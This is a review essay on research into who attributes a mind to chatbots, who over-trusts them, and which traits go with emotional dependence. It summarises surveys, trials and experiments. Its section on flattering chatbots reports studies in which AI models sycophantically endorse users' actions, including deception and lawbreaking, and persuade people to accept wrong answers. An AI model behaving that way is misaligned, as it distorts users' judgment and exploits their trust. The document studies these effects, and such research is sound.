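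The results for age are mixed. The stepwise model predicted that a person 20 years older would score 0.8 points higher on anthropomorphizing Replika, but in an earlier study younger adults scored higher on the IDAQ. LASSO dropped age. Fabes and colleagues report only small and inconsistent gender differences across countries, and these concern trust in AI.

Culture may affect the consequences of anthropomorphism more than how much people anthropomorphize. Fabes and colleagues cite a 2025 international study by Robin Schimmelpfennig and others, in which humanlike design increased anthropomorphism, but its effects on engagement and trust varied across the world. The study also found that lonelier people anthropomorphized chatbots more, contrary to the Replika trial.

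Few of these findings have been repeated using the same outcome. The link with wanting contact appeared in three surveys, but all three were of the same 78 Replika users. The much larger study of gadgets gives some support for a weak or absent link with loneliness, though Schimmelpfennig's result counts against it. Researchers have not yet shown that any personality trait consistently predicts mind attribution to chatbots.

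### The chatbot and the conversation

What a chatbot writes also affects how conscious it seems. *AI models as consciousness attributors* describes a survey in which emotional expression and the chatbot's comments on its own thinking, such as admitting that it might be wrong, mattered more than signs of knowledge. People differed in which cues influenced them, and the same remark could make a chatbot seem more conscious to one person and less conscious to another.

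Averages can hide such differences. If a chatbot saying "I felt sad when you left" raises half of people's ratings by 20 points and lowers the other half's by 20, the average effect is zero, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the cue doesn't matter. Similarly, a trait could make people respond strongly to one chatbot but have no effect with another.

The topic of conversation matters too. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, analysed more than 2,000 interactions and found that the language model seemed more humanlike when the topic was personal, such as relationship advice, than when it was objective. Two people with the same traits may therefore see the same chatbot differently if one asks only for recipes and the other asks about a divorce.

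Friendly conversation may have a modest effect on how lifelike chatbots seem. In *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions*, 52 people rated AI chatbots as more alive and lifelike after several days of friendly chat than after a period of journaling (*d* = 0.33). They also rated the chatbots as more humanlike, but this difference was not statistically significant (*d* = 0.25). The two effects are so similar in size that friendly chat probably doesn't affect the two ratings differently.

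Fabes and colleagues try to bring these influences together in the User-In-Context framework, which adapts the psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner's theory of child development. Bronfenbrenner placed the child inside a series of wider settings, such as family, school and culture. Fabes and colleagues put the user and the chatbot at the centre and surround them with five layers:

| Layer | Examples |
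|---|---|
| Immediate setting | Voice or text, private or shared use, tool or companion |
| Links between settings | Whether habits from work carry over to home |
| Outside decisions | Price, content rules, updates to the model |
| Culture | Enthusiasm or alarm about AI |
| Time | How long and how often the person has used the chatbot |

Their most useful point is that a chatbot with memory adapts to its user while the user learns how to talk to it, so after 500 conversations two people may be using quite different chatbots. An anxious user, for example, might get more reassurance because they keep asking for it, and that reassurance might make the chatbot seem more caring. We couldn't then cleanly separate the effect of the person's trait from the effect of the chatbot's behaviour, since the trait helped to produce the behaviour. An experiment with one ten-minute conversation would not capture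 this process.

Fabes and colleagues acknowledge that the framework leaves open how much each layer matters and what causes what. It is also hard to test. They expect inconsistent findings when so many influences interact, so almost any pattern of results would fit. The framework is better understood as a list of things to measure than as an explanation of who attributes a mind.

### Simulated users

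Researchers can't randomly assign attachment anxiety to people, but they can tell a language model to act like an anxiously attached person. Yan and colleagues used this method to simulate 23,400 conversations, with one model playing the user and another the assistant. Each simulated user had either an ordinary description or one with one of 13 characteristics added. The assistant was neutral, encouraged the user's independence, or was sycophantic, putting the user's comfort first and going along with whatever they said.

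Yan and colleagues then measured the percentage of the user's messages that treated the assistant as having a mind. Nine of the 13 characteristics raised it. These were the six largest effects:

| Characteristic added to the simulated user | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Attachment anxiety | 13.4 |
| Extraversion | 12.1 |
| Unmet need for social contact | 10.2 |
| Openness | 8.5 |
| Wish to understand and predict things | 7.6 |
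| Neuroticism | 5.2 |

Little experience of AI, low knowledge of AI and a tendency to think in terms of groups had smaller effects. The assistant's social style barely mattered. An assistant told to be sycophantic raised users' mind attribution by 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant, and one told to encourage independence left it unchanged. The instructions did change how the assistants behaved, since sycophantic ones referred to their own mental states 15.2 points more often than neutral ones. Giving the assistant facts about the user, as if it remembered them, raised users' mind attribution by 3.2 points.

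These results fit some of the earlier findings, especially Bartz and colleagues' result on attachment anxiety, but they are weak evidence about people. The description of an anxiously attached user included a desire for closeness, and the model generated messages in which that user confided in the assistant and asked for its views. Language models are trained on human writing, which includes stories about needy people and probably psychologists' theories about them. A simulation may therefore reproduce what people believe about anxious attachment, whether or not it is true.

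The effects also depended heavily on which model played the user. Attachment anxiety raised mind attribution by 24.0 points with Claude Haiku 5.5, but by only 1.6 with GPT-6.1 Sol. None of the 13 characteristics had a statistically significant effect with all four models. We would hesitate to call such a result replicated if it came from four human samples.

Some effects were hard to interpret even within the simulation. Describing the user as very experienced with AI raised mind attribution by 3.6 points, almost as much as describing them as inexperienced. Simulated extraverts attributed more of a mind to the assistant, whereas extraverts in the Replika trial's stepwise model anthropomorphized the chatbot less. Perhaps the results differ because the simulation's measure counted questions like "What do you think?", which a talkative character is likely to ask. When Yan and colleagues excluded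 requests for the assistant's view, the effects of extraversion and attachment anxiety fell by about half.

The finding that the assistant's style hardly mattered is especially doubtful. Yan and colleagues cite research by Myke Cohen and others, who ran similar experiments with simulated users and with people, and found that the AI's characteristics mattered much more to the people. It is also hard to compare the user's characteristics with the assistant's style, because each depends on the wording of a short instruction, and stronger wording in either could change which seemed to matter more.

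Yan and colleagues present their results as hypotheses to test on people. One such test would measure participants' attachment anxiety weeks beforehand, then have them talk to a warm chatbot and a neutral one, discussing a personal topic and a practical topic with each. Researchers could then compare the effects of the person, the chatbot and the topic, and see whether anxiously attached people respond more strongly to warmth than others do.

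## Do people who see a mind in a chatbot trust it too much?

A common worry about humanlike chatbots is that people who see a mind in one will trust it and then follow its bad advice. On this view, Marta didn't check what the chatbot told her about holiday pay because she feels that it understands her. The worry depends on three claims, any of which could be false: people who attribute more of a mind to a chatbot trust it more, people who trust it more rely on it more, and at least some of that extra reliance is on wrong answers.

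### Measuring over-trust

When advice comes as a number, psychologists often measure reliance by the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose Marta guesses that the bakery will need 400 kg of flour in December. The chatbot suggests 600 kg, and she orders 550 kg. Her weight of advice is (550 − 400) / (600 − 400) = 0.75, so she moved three-quarters of the way towards the chatbot's figure. The weight would be 0 if she had ignored the advice and 1 if she had ordered the full 600 kg.

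Weight of advice measures reliance, not over-trust. Marta's is 0.75 whether the chatbot made her estimate better or worse. Listening to it cut her error from 180 kg to 30 kg if the bakery turns out to need 580 kg, but raised her error from 20 kg to 130 kg if the bakery needs 420 kg.

To detect over-trust, researchers need to compare how often people accept wrong advice with how often they accept right advice. In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), health workers followed 84.7 per cent of a chatbot's correct answers and 58.7 per cent of its incorrect ones. Treated as hit and false-alarm rates, these figures give a *d′* of about 0.8, which means the workers had some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and a *c* of about −0.6, which means they leaned towards accepting both.

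A trust rating alone doesn't show whether someone over-trusts a chatbot. Someone who rates their trust at 6 out of 7 may use the chatbot only to convert ounces to grams, which it almost always does correctly. Someone else may rate their trust at 3 and still follow eight in ten pieces of wrong legal advice it gives, because checking is tedious.

### Intelligence and feelings

*The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) compared 410 US adults' views of ChatGPT's mind with how often they took its advice. Participants answered 40 questions, such as whether Colombia or Germany has more people. After each answer, they saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The advice actually came from people who had done the task earlier.

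Participants also rated, from 1 to 100, how conscious ChatGPT was and how capable it was of 20 mental states. Ten of these concerned intelligence, such as reasoning and memory, and ten concerned experience, such as happiness and fear. The average rating was 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience.

When the advice contradicted their first answer, participants switched 58 per cent of the time. Those who attributed more intelligence to ChatGPT switched more often, while those who attributed a greater capacity for experience to it switched somewhat less often. People who thought it more conscious were, if anything, slightly less likely to switch (*r* = −0.10), and the researchers found strong evidence against a positive correlation.

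People who attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT said they trusted its advice more in general (*r* = 0.25), and people who said they trusted it more took more of its advice (*r* = 0.41). If attributing consciousness affected advice-taking only through this stated trust, consciousness attribution and advice-taking should correlate at about 0.25 × 0.41, or 0.10. The actual correlation was negative. A study that used only questionnaires would have seemed to support the worry that people trust humanlike chatbots too much.

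The result for experience is less certain than the one for intelligence. Its *p*-value was just under 0.05 (0.042), which is hard to interpret because the researchers decided to recruit more people after analysing the first 200. Their Bayesian analysis, which is less vulnerable to this problem, supported both results.

However, the experiment didn't show that anyone over-trusted ChatGPT. The advice was right 62.5 per cent of the time, and participants' own first answers 62.7 per cent. There were only two options, so when the advice and a participant disagreed, one of them had to be right, and it was the advice about half the time. Always switching to the advice would therefore have worked about as well as never switching. Participants also had no way to find out which advice was bad, and those who happened to receive more accurate advice were not significantly more willing to take it.

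Another approach is to compare chatbots with advisors who certainly have minds. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer difficult questions about physics, probability and logic, then discuss some of them by text with an advisor. The advisor was either GPT-5 or another participant, and had to argue for an answer the researchers assigned. Participants ended up agreeing 83 per cent of the time with GPT-5 and 65 per cent of the time with human advisors.

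The researchers did not tell participants which kind of advisor they had. Of those advised by GPT-5, 94 per cent correctly judged that it was an AI. Those with a human advisor were split almost evenly, and those who thought the advisor was human were persuaded about as often as those who thought it was an AI. If people found factual advice more persuasive because they saw a mind behind it, we would expect believing that the advisor was human to matter too, although this is not the same as believing that a chatbot has a mind. GPT-5's advantage may have come from its messages, which were about four times as long and used much more mathematics.

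### Who accepts wrong answers?

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) adapted the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose problems have tempting wrong answers. In one problem from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to be right on some problems and wrong on others.

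In the first of three experiments, people without a chatbot got about 46 per cent of the problems right, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. People with a chatbot got 71 per cent right when it was correct and about 31 per cent when it was wrong. Across the experiments, which included 1,372 people, participants were more likely to adopt the AI's wrong answers if they trusted AI more, had lower fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems), or had a lower need for cognition (how much a person enjoys effortful thinking).

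Need for cognition also predicted resistance in Jones and colleagues' experiments, but the effect was small: a person one standard deviation higher on it was about 3.9 percentage points less likely to be persuaded by the chatbot. Feedback on the chatbot's earlier answers made a much larger difference. In one experiment, a chatbot that had been wrong four times in a row argued against an answer that the participant had got right and was, on average, 95 per cent sure of. It persuaded 48 per cent of participants who had not learned that its earlier answers were wrong, but only 21 per cent of those who had. That 27-point gap is about seven times the difference predicted by one standard deviation in need for cognition.

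In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), people who generally trusted chatbots more were more likely to agree with one, whether it was right or wrong. The 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions, each with the chatbot's answer already on the screen, and could search the web or use other chatbots. The chatbot was right half the time. A person one standard deviation more trusting had about twice the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to 67 per cent, and about 1.7 times the odds of agreeing with a right one. Over all six questions, more trusting people were about as accurate as everyone else.

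People who trust chatbots more are therefore more exposed to a bad one but also benefit more from a good one. Yazan and colleagues measured trust after the questions, so it is hard to be sure that trust came first.

Whether people checked the chatbot's answers seemed to depend more on the person than on the question. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited websites other than AI tools for every question, and 63 did so for none. People who were more trusting checked less. Visiting these websites did not predict greater accuracy, but consulting another AI tool did. This may be because the researchers chose questions on which many web sources were misleading.

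Self-reported knowledge of a subject gave people little protection against accepting mistakes about it. In Yazan and colleagues' study, people who felt more familiar with a topic were more likely to accept wrong answers. Jones and colleagues found that people who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability gave more accurate first answers but were no better at resisting the chatbot. Both studies used people's ratings of their own knowledge, and people with real expertise might do better.

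People who are already confident in a right answer may be less likely to accept a chatbot's wrong advice, but confidence gained from the conversation may contribute to over-trust. Jones and colleagues measured confidence before the advice. Their model predicts that a chatbot arguing for a wrong answer will persuade 82 per cent of people who are right but only 50 per cent sure, and 60 per cent of those who are right and 90 per cent sure. Yazan and colleagues measured confidence after participants had answered, and also found that confident people agreed less with wrong advice. But Shaw and Nave found that using a chatbot made people more confident even when it had misled them.

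The evidence on AI literacy, meaning how well people understand and can use AI, is inconsistent. In Yazan and colleagues' study, people who rated themselves as more familiar with chatbots gave more right answers when the chatbot was wrong. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), people who rated their AI literacy higher relied on AI advice more. One possible reason is that self-ratings partly measure confidence. The same paper cites research that tested people's knowledge objectively and found that those who knew less were more receptive to AI.

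The evidence here is too limited to show that older people over-trust chatbots. Older participants in Yazan and colleagues' study reported lower chatbot literacy (*r* = −0.20), but the researchers left age out of their models of who accepted wrong answers. In a survey of 900 Americans, older people reported slightly more trust in AI after adjustment for other factors, but a trust rating doesn't show whether they are easier to mislead.

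### Attachment and knowledge of AI

*Seeking With Sentiment* (Zhang and Sreepada, 2026) surveyed only people who used generative AI at least twice a week. Those who felt more emotionally attached to it also trusted it more, and the link was stronger among people with low AI literacy. Each additional point of attachment on a seven-point scale went with 0.35 points more trust among people one standard deviation below the average in literacy, and 0.27 points more among people one standard deviation above it.

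This difference is modest. We would expect two people who are three points apart in attachment to differ in trust by about 1.05 points if both have low literacy, and by about 0.81 if both have high literacy. Zhang and Sreepada write that trust was "highly dependent" on attachment for people with low literacy, but attachment also mattered for the others.

The researchers had expected people who saw AI as risky to be less swayed by their feelings. Instead, attachment was more strongly associated with trust in this group (0.42 per point, compared with 0.29 among people who saw less risk). A possible explanation for both results is that people who know little about AI, or think it is dangerous, have fewer other reasons to trust it, so their feelings about it may matter more. People with other reasons may trust it whether or not they are attached.

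The survey measured attachment to AI, not mind attribution, and it can't show whether attachment leads to trust or the reverse. It didn't show people any wrong answers from AI, so it doesn't show that attached people with low literacy are more often deceived. Among equally attached people, those with higher literacy used AI more for health and political information, which could expose them to more of its mistakes.

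### Chatbots that flatter

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 leading models for sycophancy, or undue agreement and praise. The models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did, even when users described deceiving someone or breaking the law. In three experiments with 2,405 people, a single interaction with a sycophantic model made participants more convinced they were right and less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict with another person. Participants also trusted and preferred the sycophantic models.

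This kind of over-trust differs from accepting a wrong answer about physics. When a user describes an argument with a friend, the chatbot gets only one side of it, so it often lacks the information to judge who is to blame. A user who treats its approval as settling the question trusts it too much, however well it answers factual questions.

Cheng and colleagues recruited from the general population, not from groups already thought to be vulnerable, and the effects remained after they adjusted for demographics and familiarity with AI. Flattery is therefore unlikely to work only on an unusual few, but it may still affect some people more than others. Adjusting for age doesn't test whether the effect varies with age. To test for such differences, researchers need to compare the effect of flattery in older and younger people, or in people with high and low need for cognition.

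Flattery was also associated with persuasion in Jones and colleagues' conversations, where the odds that the chatbot would persuade the participant were about 2.5 times as high when its first message flattered them. But the researchers did not assign flattery at random, so some chatbots may have flattered people who already seemed ready to agree. GPT-5 also persuaded people very often but flattered them in only 8 per cent of comparable conversations, compared with 40 per cent for the earlier model GPT-4.5, so flattery can't be the main reason for GPT-5's success.

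Yazan and colleagues did assign a warm style at random. Their warm chatbot opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis, but otherwise gave the same answers as the neutral one. It roughly doubled the odds that participants would agree with a wrong answer, although it did not significantly reduce how many questions they got right. In the study of health workers, participants accepted 90 per cent of wrong advice from a chatbot presented as a friend, but 9 per cent from one that spoke for the health department. However, *Personalized to Persuade* found that warmth did not significantly change people's trust, perhaps because they already see chatbots as warm.

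People without any of the traits above can still over-rely on AI. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that everyone has limited time and attention, and may accept an answer because checking it would take too much of both. When Jones and colleagues chose the questions participants were least sure about and gave no feedback, the chatbot changed people's minds 89 per cent of the time, which leaves little room for traits to make a difference.

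### The believer and the person who believes the answers

People who think a chatbot has feelings don't seem especially likely to accept its false answers to factual questions. Colombatto and colleagues found that people who attributed more subjective experience to a chatbot tended to take less of its advice. They also found that people who used companion apps such as Replika more often attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT but took less of its advice. Similarly, *Personalized to Persuade* found that trust in the AI's competence predicted reliance, while emotional trust did not.

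People who already trust chatbots and dislike effortful thinking are the most likely to accept a false answer from one. They may well consider chatbots intelligent, since attributing intelligence to a chatbot predicts taking its advice. But Colombatto and colleagues didn't test whether attributing intelligence also predicts taking bad advice.

Colombatto and colleagues suggest that believing a chatbot can feel emotion may affect trust more when people want advice about relationships or mental health. A user who believes that a chatbot cares about her, for example, might give more weight to its view of her marriage than to its answer to a factual question. The experiments on flattery show that chatbots can distort people's judgment of their own conflicts, but they don't show that people who attribute feelings to chatbots are affected more.

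Marta's remark that her chatbot understands her is therefore a poor guide to whether she will check what it tells her about holiday pay. It would be more useful to know how clever she thinks it is and whether she usually finds out when it is wrong.

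## Which traits go with emotional dependence on chatbots?

Some people find even a short break from their chatbot distressing, or try to cut down and can't. Surveys link this dependence to several traits, most often attachment anxiety and loneliness. The correlations vary a great deal, partly because researchers disagree about what counts as dependence. Most studies also measured the traits and the dependence at the same time, so they can't show which came first.

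### Two surveys in China

Heng and Zhang (2025), in *Attachment Anxiety and Problematic Use of Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 504 Chinese adults who had used conversational AI. Their average age was 22.5. The survey measured attachment anxiety, emotional attachment to the AI, and problematic use, meaning addictive use that harms daily life. One of the six statements about problematic use was about trying and failing to cut down. The survey also measured what they call anthropomorphic tendency, but its statements, such as "I think AI is alive", measure views about AI rather than trait anthropomorphism.

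*When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* (Liu, Shih and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 666 adults in China, recruited from online communities for users of AI companions. The survey measured loneliness, attachment anxiety and how humanlike participants found their companion. It also asked how far talking to the companion satisfied their needs for autonomy, competence and connection with others, which self-determination theory, a theory of motivation, treats as basic.

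The two surveys found these correlations:

| | With problematic use (Heng and Zhang) | With emotional dependence (Liu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | Not measured | 0.19 |
| Attachment anxiety | 0.48 | About 0.2 |
| Needs satisfied by the companion | Not measured | 0.53 |
| Seeing the AI as humanlike | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Emotional attachment to the AI | 0.80 | Not measured separately |

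People's answers about the chatbot correlate with dependence much more strongly than their answers about the rest of their lives do. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.48 means that about 66 in 100 people with above-average attachment anxiety would also be above average in problematic use. At a correlation of 0.2, the number would be about 56, and with no correlation it would be 50.

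The surveys may have produced different results for attachment anxiety because they sampled different people. Heng and Zhang included anyone who had used conversational AI, while Liu and colleagues recruited where companion users gather. If attachment anxiety mainly affects whether someone takes up a companion, it will matter less among people who already have one. The same is true of loneliness. A survey of companion users can't show whether lonely people are more likely to become companion users.

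*The Influence of Attachment Style Variations on Problematic Use of AI Chatbots*, a preprint based on 534 questionnaires, also links anxious attachment to problematic use. The direction of the link is therefore fairly consistent, but its size varies. Heng and Zhang's paper, which gives the larger figure, also contains some careless reporting, since its counts of men and women add up to 509, not 504.

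Heng and Zhang propose that anxious people become attached to the chatbot, and that this attachment leads to problematic use. Their published correlations allow a rough check. The standardised coefficient for attachment anxiety falls from 0.48 to about 0.19 after adjusting for how humanlike people find AI, and to about 0.06 after also adjusting for emotional attachment to the AI. We would expect this if their explanation is right, because adjusting for emotional attachment removes the route by which anxiety has its effect. But we would see the same drop if the questions about emotional attachment and problematic use measured nearly the same thing.

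They also found that the link between attachment anxiety and problematic use depended on how humanlike people found AI. Among people equally attached to the chatbot, each extra point of attachment anxiety went with 0.17 points more problematic use if they found AI very humanlike. If they didn't, the difference was only 0.006 points and not statistically significant. The anxiety and problematic use scales both run from 1 to 5, so even the larger effect is small.

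Liu and colleagues tested a similar idea about loneliness. Loneliness was barely associated with dependence after they adjusted for how humanlike the companion seemed and how well it satisfied people's needs (standardised coefficient β = 0.016). But having one's needs satisfied was more strongly associated with dependence among lonelier people, with a coefficient of about 0.23 at low loneliness and about 0.41 at high loneliness.

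The paper's title is based on this second result, which is fragile. Among the 583 people who used one of five named companion apps, the difference was smaller and no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.083). It was large among the 83 people who used something else. Among Character.AI users, it was slightly reversed, though that could easily be chance. Liu and colleagues accept that the finding depends on the platform and needs replication.

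### Closeness, delegation and loss of control

The correlation of 0.80 between emotional attachment and problematic use is high for two supposedly different things. Adjusting for random error in the two questionnaires raises it to about 0.86. Perhaps most people who feel close to a chatbot lose control of their use, or both questionnaires may be measuring the same general enthusiasm.

Average problematic use was also low, at 2.1 on a scale from 1 ("very rarely") to 5 ("very often"), so many of the differences between participants are between people with little difficulty and people with almost none. A trait that distinguishes these two groups may not distinguish either of them from people with severe problems, such as someone who has stopped sleeping.

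Liu and colleagues' dependence scale has six statements. Three are about control, such as feeling irritable or anxious without access. The other three are about feeling that the companion "really understands me as a person", needing it for emotional stability, and sometimes putting it before real people. Marta can easily do without her chatbot, but she would agree that it understands her, which would raise her dependence score. The questionnaire on humanlikeness also asks whether the companion understands subtle meanings and emotions, so some of the correlation of 0.56 may come from asking people nearly the same question twice.

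Liu and colleagues checked whether the three statements about control measured something different from the other three. In their model, the two sets correlated at 0.9998, so they kept a single score. This is surprising, because we would expect at least some people to report feeling understood by a companion but not failing to cut down, or the reverse. Respondents may have answered all six statements from one overall feeling about the app, or from a habit of agreeing. The researchers acknowledge that relying on a single self-report survey could have inflated their correlations.

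These faults are common. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use and compared what the researchers said they were measuring with the questions they asked. Many had adapted scales for addiction to smartphones, social media or computers, and one had borrowed seven questions from a scale for fast food addiction. Another study's scale included these three statements:

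- "I often use ChatGPT involuntarily"
- "ChatGPT is like an intimate friend"
- "I always prefer to use ChatGPT to find information"

A librarian who finds ChatGPT handy could agree strongly with the last and reject the other two. Someone else might get the same total by describing ChatGPT as a friend, so a researcher who correlates the total with loneliness won't know which kind of user the result describes.

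Only three of the 37 studies that Dagnino and colleagues reviewed measured emotional dependence mainly through the bond people felt. Dependence correlated with loneliness in two of them, social anxiety in one and anxious attachment in one. This is little evidence that these traits predict emotional dependence in particular. More studies used questions about compulsive use, and in those, researchers examined depression more often than any other correlate. Four studies found a positive link, though its size varied considerably.

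Definitions of closeness can cause the same problem. Huang and Lan found that neuroticism and openness were related to intimacy with AI companions, but they also identified addiction as one of the key attributes of that intimacy. If addiction is part of intimacy, a trait that goes with intimacy will partly go with addiction by definition.

Measuring the time people spend with a chatbot can't replace a good scale of emotional dependence. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* points out that people with similar amounts of use can be using a chatbot for casual enjoyment, for occasional reassurance or as a central way of managing their emotions.

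Yan compared ten scales for dependence, attachment and problematic use, and listed measurement invariance, meaning whether a scale measures the same thing in different groups, as a gap for all ten. In Dagnino and colleagues' review, the few studies that examined age and gender found more compulsive use among younger people and men. These groups may have more trouble controlling their use, or they may just interpret the questions differently.

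Yan also found that researchers had not established whether high scores on these scales predict later problems. This limits the scales' use in research as well as in screening.

Borrowing terms from the psychology of human relationships creates further problems. Waseda University describes a scale that applies ideas about human attachment to relationships with AI, but says the findings do not mean people are forming genuine emotional attachments to AI. Someone can enjoy chatting with a chatbot every evening without being attached to it in the sense used in classic attachment theory, where an attached person wants to stay close to someone, turns to them in distress, feels secure enough with them to explore the world, and suffers when they are apart.

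A review led by psychologists Onour Impram and Attila Szabo applied this stricter standard to 12 studies of robots and chatbots. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports that the studies established neither true attachment nor a distinct behavioural addiction. The set was small and not exhaustive, and the original search records no longer existed. The review therefore shows a lack of evidence for attachment or addiction, but does not rule out either. A habit can also seriously harm someone without meeting the criteria for addiction.

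### What people type

Surveys depend on how people describe themselves, so records of their chatbot conversations are a useful check. In *Do Attachment Styles Shape ChatGPT Usage?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) surveyed 168 young adults who had used ChatGPT at least ten times in the previous two weeks. The attachment questionnaire was about romantic relationships and included statements such as "I need a lot of reassurance that I am loved by my partner". Participants also exported their ChatGPT histories, of which 105 were in English and long enough to use.

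People with more attachment anxiety reported more emotional engagement with ChatGPT (*r* = 0.40). They were more likely to say they felt understood by it, felt relief after discussing personal matters with it, and found it easier to share struggles with it than with people. After adjustment for age, gender and how often people used ChatGPT, attachment anxiety and avoidance together explained a further 13.5 per cent of the variance in emotional engagement, nearly all of it due to anxiety. People with more attachment anxiety also trusted ChatGPT's information more, while those with more attachment avoidance trusted it less.

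However, this link is with closeness, not dependence. The paper's introduction says that anxious users showed increased dependence, but the survey had only one question about dependence, on whether people worried that they relied too heavily on ChatGPT for tasks. The link between their answers and attachment anxiety was not statistically significant. The question is also a poor test of emotional dependence, because someone may worry about using ChatGPT for every essay without needing it for comfort, and people who do need it for comfort may not be worried.

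The chat histories covered three months to three years. Wang and colleagues analysed 19,930 short messages, leaving out longer ones to avoid pasted homework and code. They counted words of different kinds and averaged the counts for each person, so that people who wrote a lot didn't dominate. More anxious participants used more emotional words (*r* = 0.31), more words such as "I" and "my" (*r* = 0.28) and more words about the future (*r* = 0.28).

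People with more attachment anxiety did not send ChatGPT noticeably more messages (*r* = 0.05). With 105 people, the true correlation could plausibly be between about −0.14 and 0.24, which rules out a strong link but not a weak one. If attachment anxiety often led to compulsive use, we would expect more anxious people to send more messages. But someone can use ChatGPT compulsively and still send no more messages than a busy programmer.

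Anxiously attached people may use the same emotional wording when they write to friends, a landlord or a search engine. To show that the wording reflects a relationship with ChatGPT, researchers would need to compare it with messages the same people sent elsewhere.

Wang and colleagues also read ten messages from each of ten very anxious and ten very avoidant participants. Most of the messages in both groups concerned homework, technical help or information. The researchers classed 13 of the anxious group's 100 messages as self-expression, compared with seven of the avoidant group's 100. A single participant could account for this difference of six messages.

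Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters, may be a better place to look for dependence than ChatGPT, which is a general-purpose assistant. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,131 Character.AI users, 244 of whom also provided chat logs. People with smaller social networks were more likely to turn to the chatbots for companionship. Using them for companionship went with lower well-being, especially among people who used them intensively, disclosed a lot about themselves and had little support from other people.

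The logs are a better record of what users talked about than memory is, but they don't show whether unhappiness came before or after the conversations. Only about one in five participants provided them, and people willing to share intimate conversations may differ from those who aren't. In addition, the outcome was well-being, which can be low for many reasons unrelated to dependence.

### Following people for a month and a year

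In 2025 Fang and colleagues published a four-week trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT through text, a neutral voice, or a more engaging voice. They also assigned each person to talk about personal matters, impersonal matters, or anything they liked.

The effects of these assignments were small and mixed. For example, personal conversation slightly increased loneliness compared with open-ended conversation, but tended to reduce emotional dependence. Participants who used the voice versions at first seemed less lonely and less dependent than those who used text, but this advantage shrank among heavy users.

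Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the trial can compare a voice with text, but it can't show whether using ChatGPT makes people lonelier or more dependent than not using it. If average loneliness had changed over the four weeks, the cause might have been the chatbot, the season or filling in surveys. The 21-day Replika trial, which did have a comparison group, found no average effect on loneliness.

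In the trial, people who used ChatGPT more each day tended to be lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But the researchers did not randomly assign how long people talked, and someone who was becoming lonelier for other reasons may have talked for longer. Heavy use is also close to being part of dependence, so a correlation between the two isn't surprising.

The trial's results on traits came from exploratory analyses. People with a stronger tendency to become emotionally attached to others were lonelier by the end, and people who trusted the chatbot more were more dependent on it. People have the tendency to become attached before they start using a chatbot, so it is a better candidate for a cause than the number of minutes they spend talking. However, it was not linked to dependence. Trust was, but it may grow along with the need for the chatbot rather than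 cause it. The trial therefore gives only indirect support to the surveys that link attachment anxiety to dependence.

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months, which made it possible to test whether changes in chatbot use come before or after changes in loneliness. The researchers found evidence for both, but with different measures. Increased social use of chatbots predicted increased loneliness, measured with a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted later increases in chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict how connected people felt.

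The study found some evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots and some that chatbots then make them lonelier, but neither measure of loneliness showed both clearly. A single question is a rough measure, and an answer may reflect a bad week. The broader measure is more stable, which makes it better at identifying people who generally lack company but perhaps worse at detecting a small change caused by a chatbot.

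The order of events also doesn't prove causation. Someone whose friend is about to move abroad may start talking to a chatbot before the friend leaves and feel isolated afterward because of the move. And the study measured social use of chatbots, which people may keep well under control, so it isn't necessarily a sign of emotional dependence.

### Which comes first?

Attachment anxiety, loneliness, social anxiety, depressive symptoms and low self-esteem recur across the studies in reviews by Yan and by Dagnino and colleagues. Yan judged that none of 22 empirical records, most of them surveys done at a single time, supported a firm causal claim. Six provided moderate evidence about the direction of an effect, and the other 16 provided less. One person selected and rated all the records, so another reviewer might have rated some differently.

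Dependence could plausibly cause several of these traits. Someone who repeatedly fails to cut down on chatbot use may think less of themselves. A person who sleeps badly because of late-night conversations may become depressed. Dependence could also lead people to see the chatbot as humanlike, since a user who needs comfort from it has a motive to believe it cares.

This is less likely for attachment anxiety, which usually develops over years of close relationships. But Wang and colleagues note that the trait is only moderately stable and can change with new relationships, especially in young adulthood. Their participants were between 18 and 25. A few months with a chatbot that always answers at once might make human partners seem unreliable.

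A third factor, such as a recent break-up, could also cause both attachment anxiety and chatbot use. One of Wang and colleagues' anxious participants told ChatGPT about missing an ex and being unable to sleep. A break-up could make someone worry more about being abandoned, which would raise their score on a questionnaire about romantic partners, and it could also make them turn to a chatbot at night. A survey taken at that time would show a link between attachment anxiety and chatbot use, even if neither had caused the other and both faded within months.

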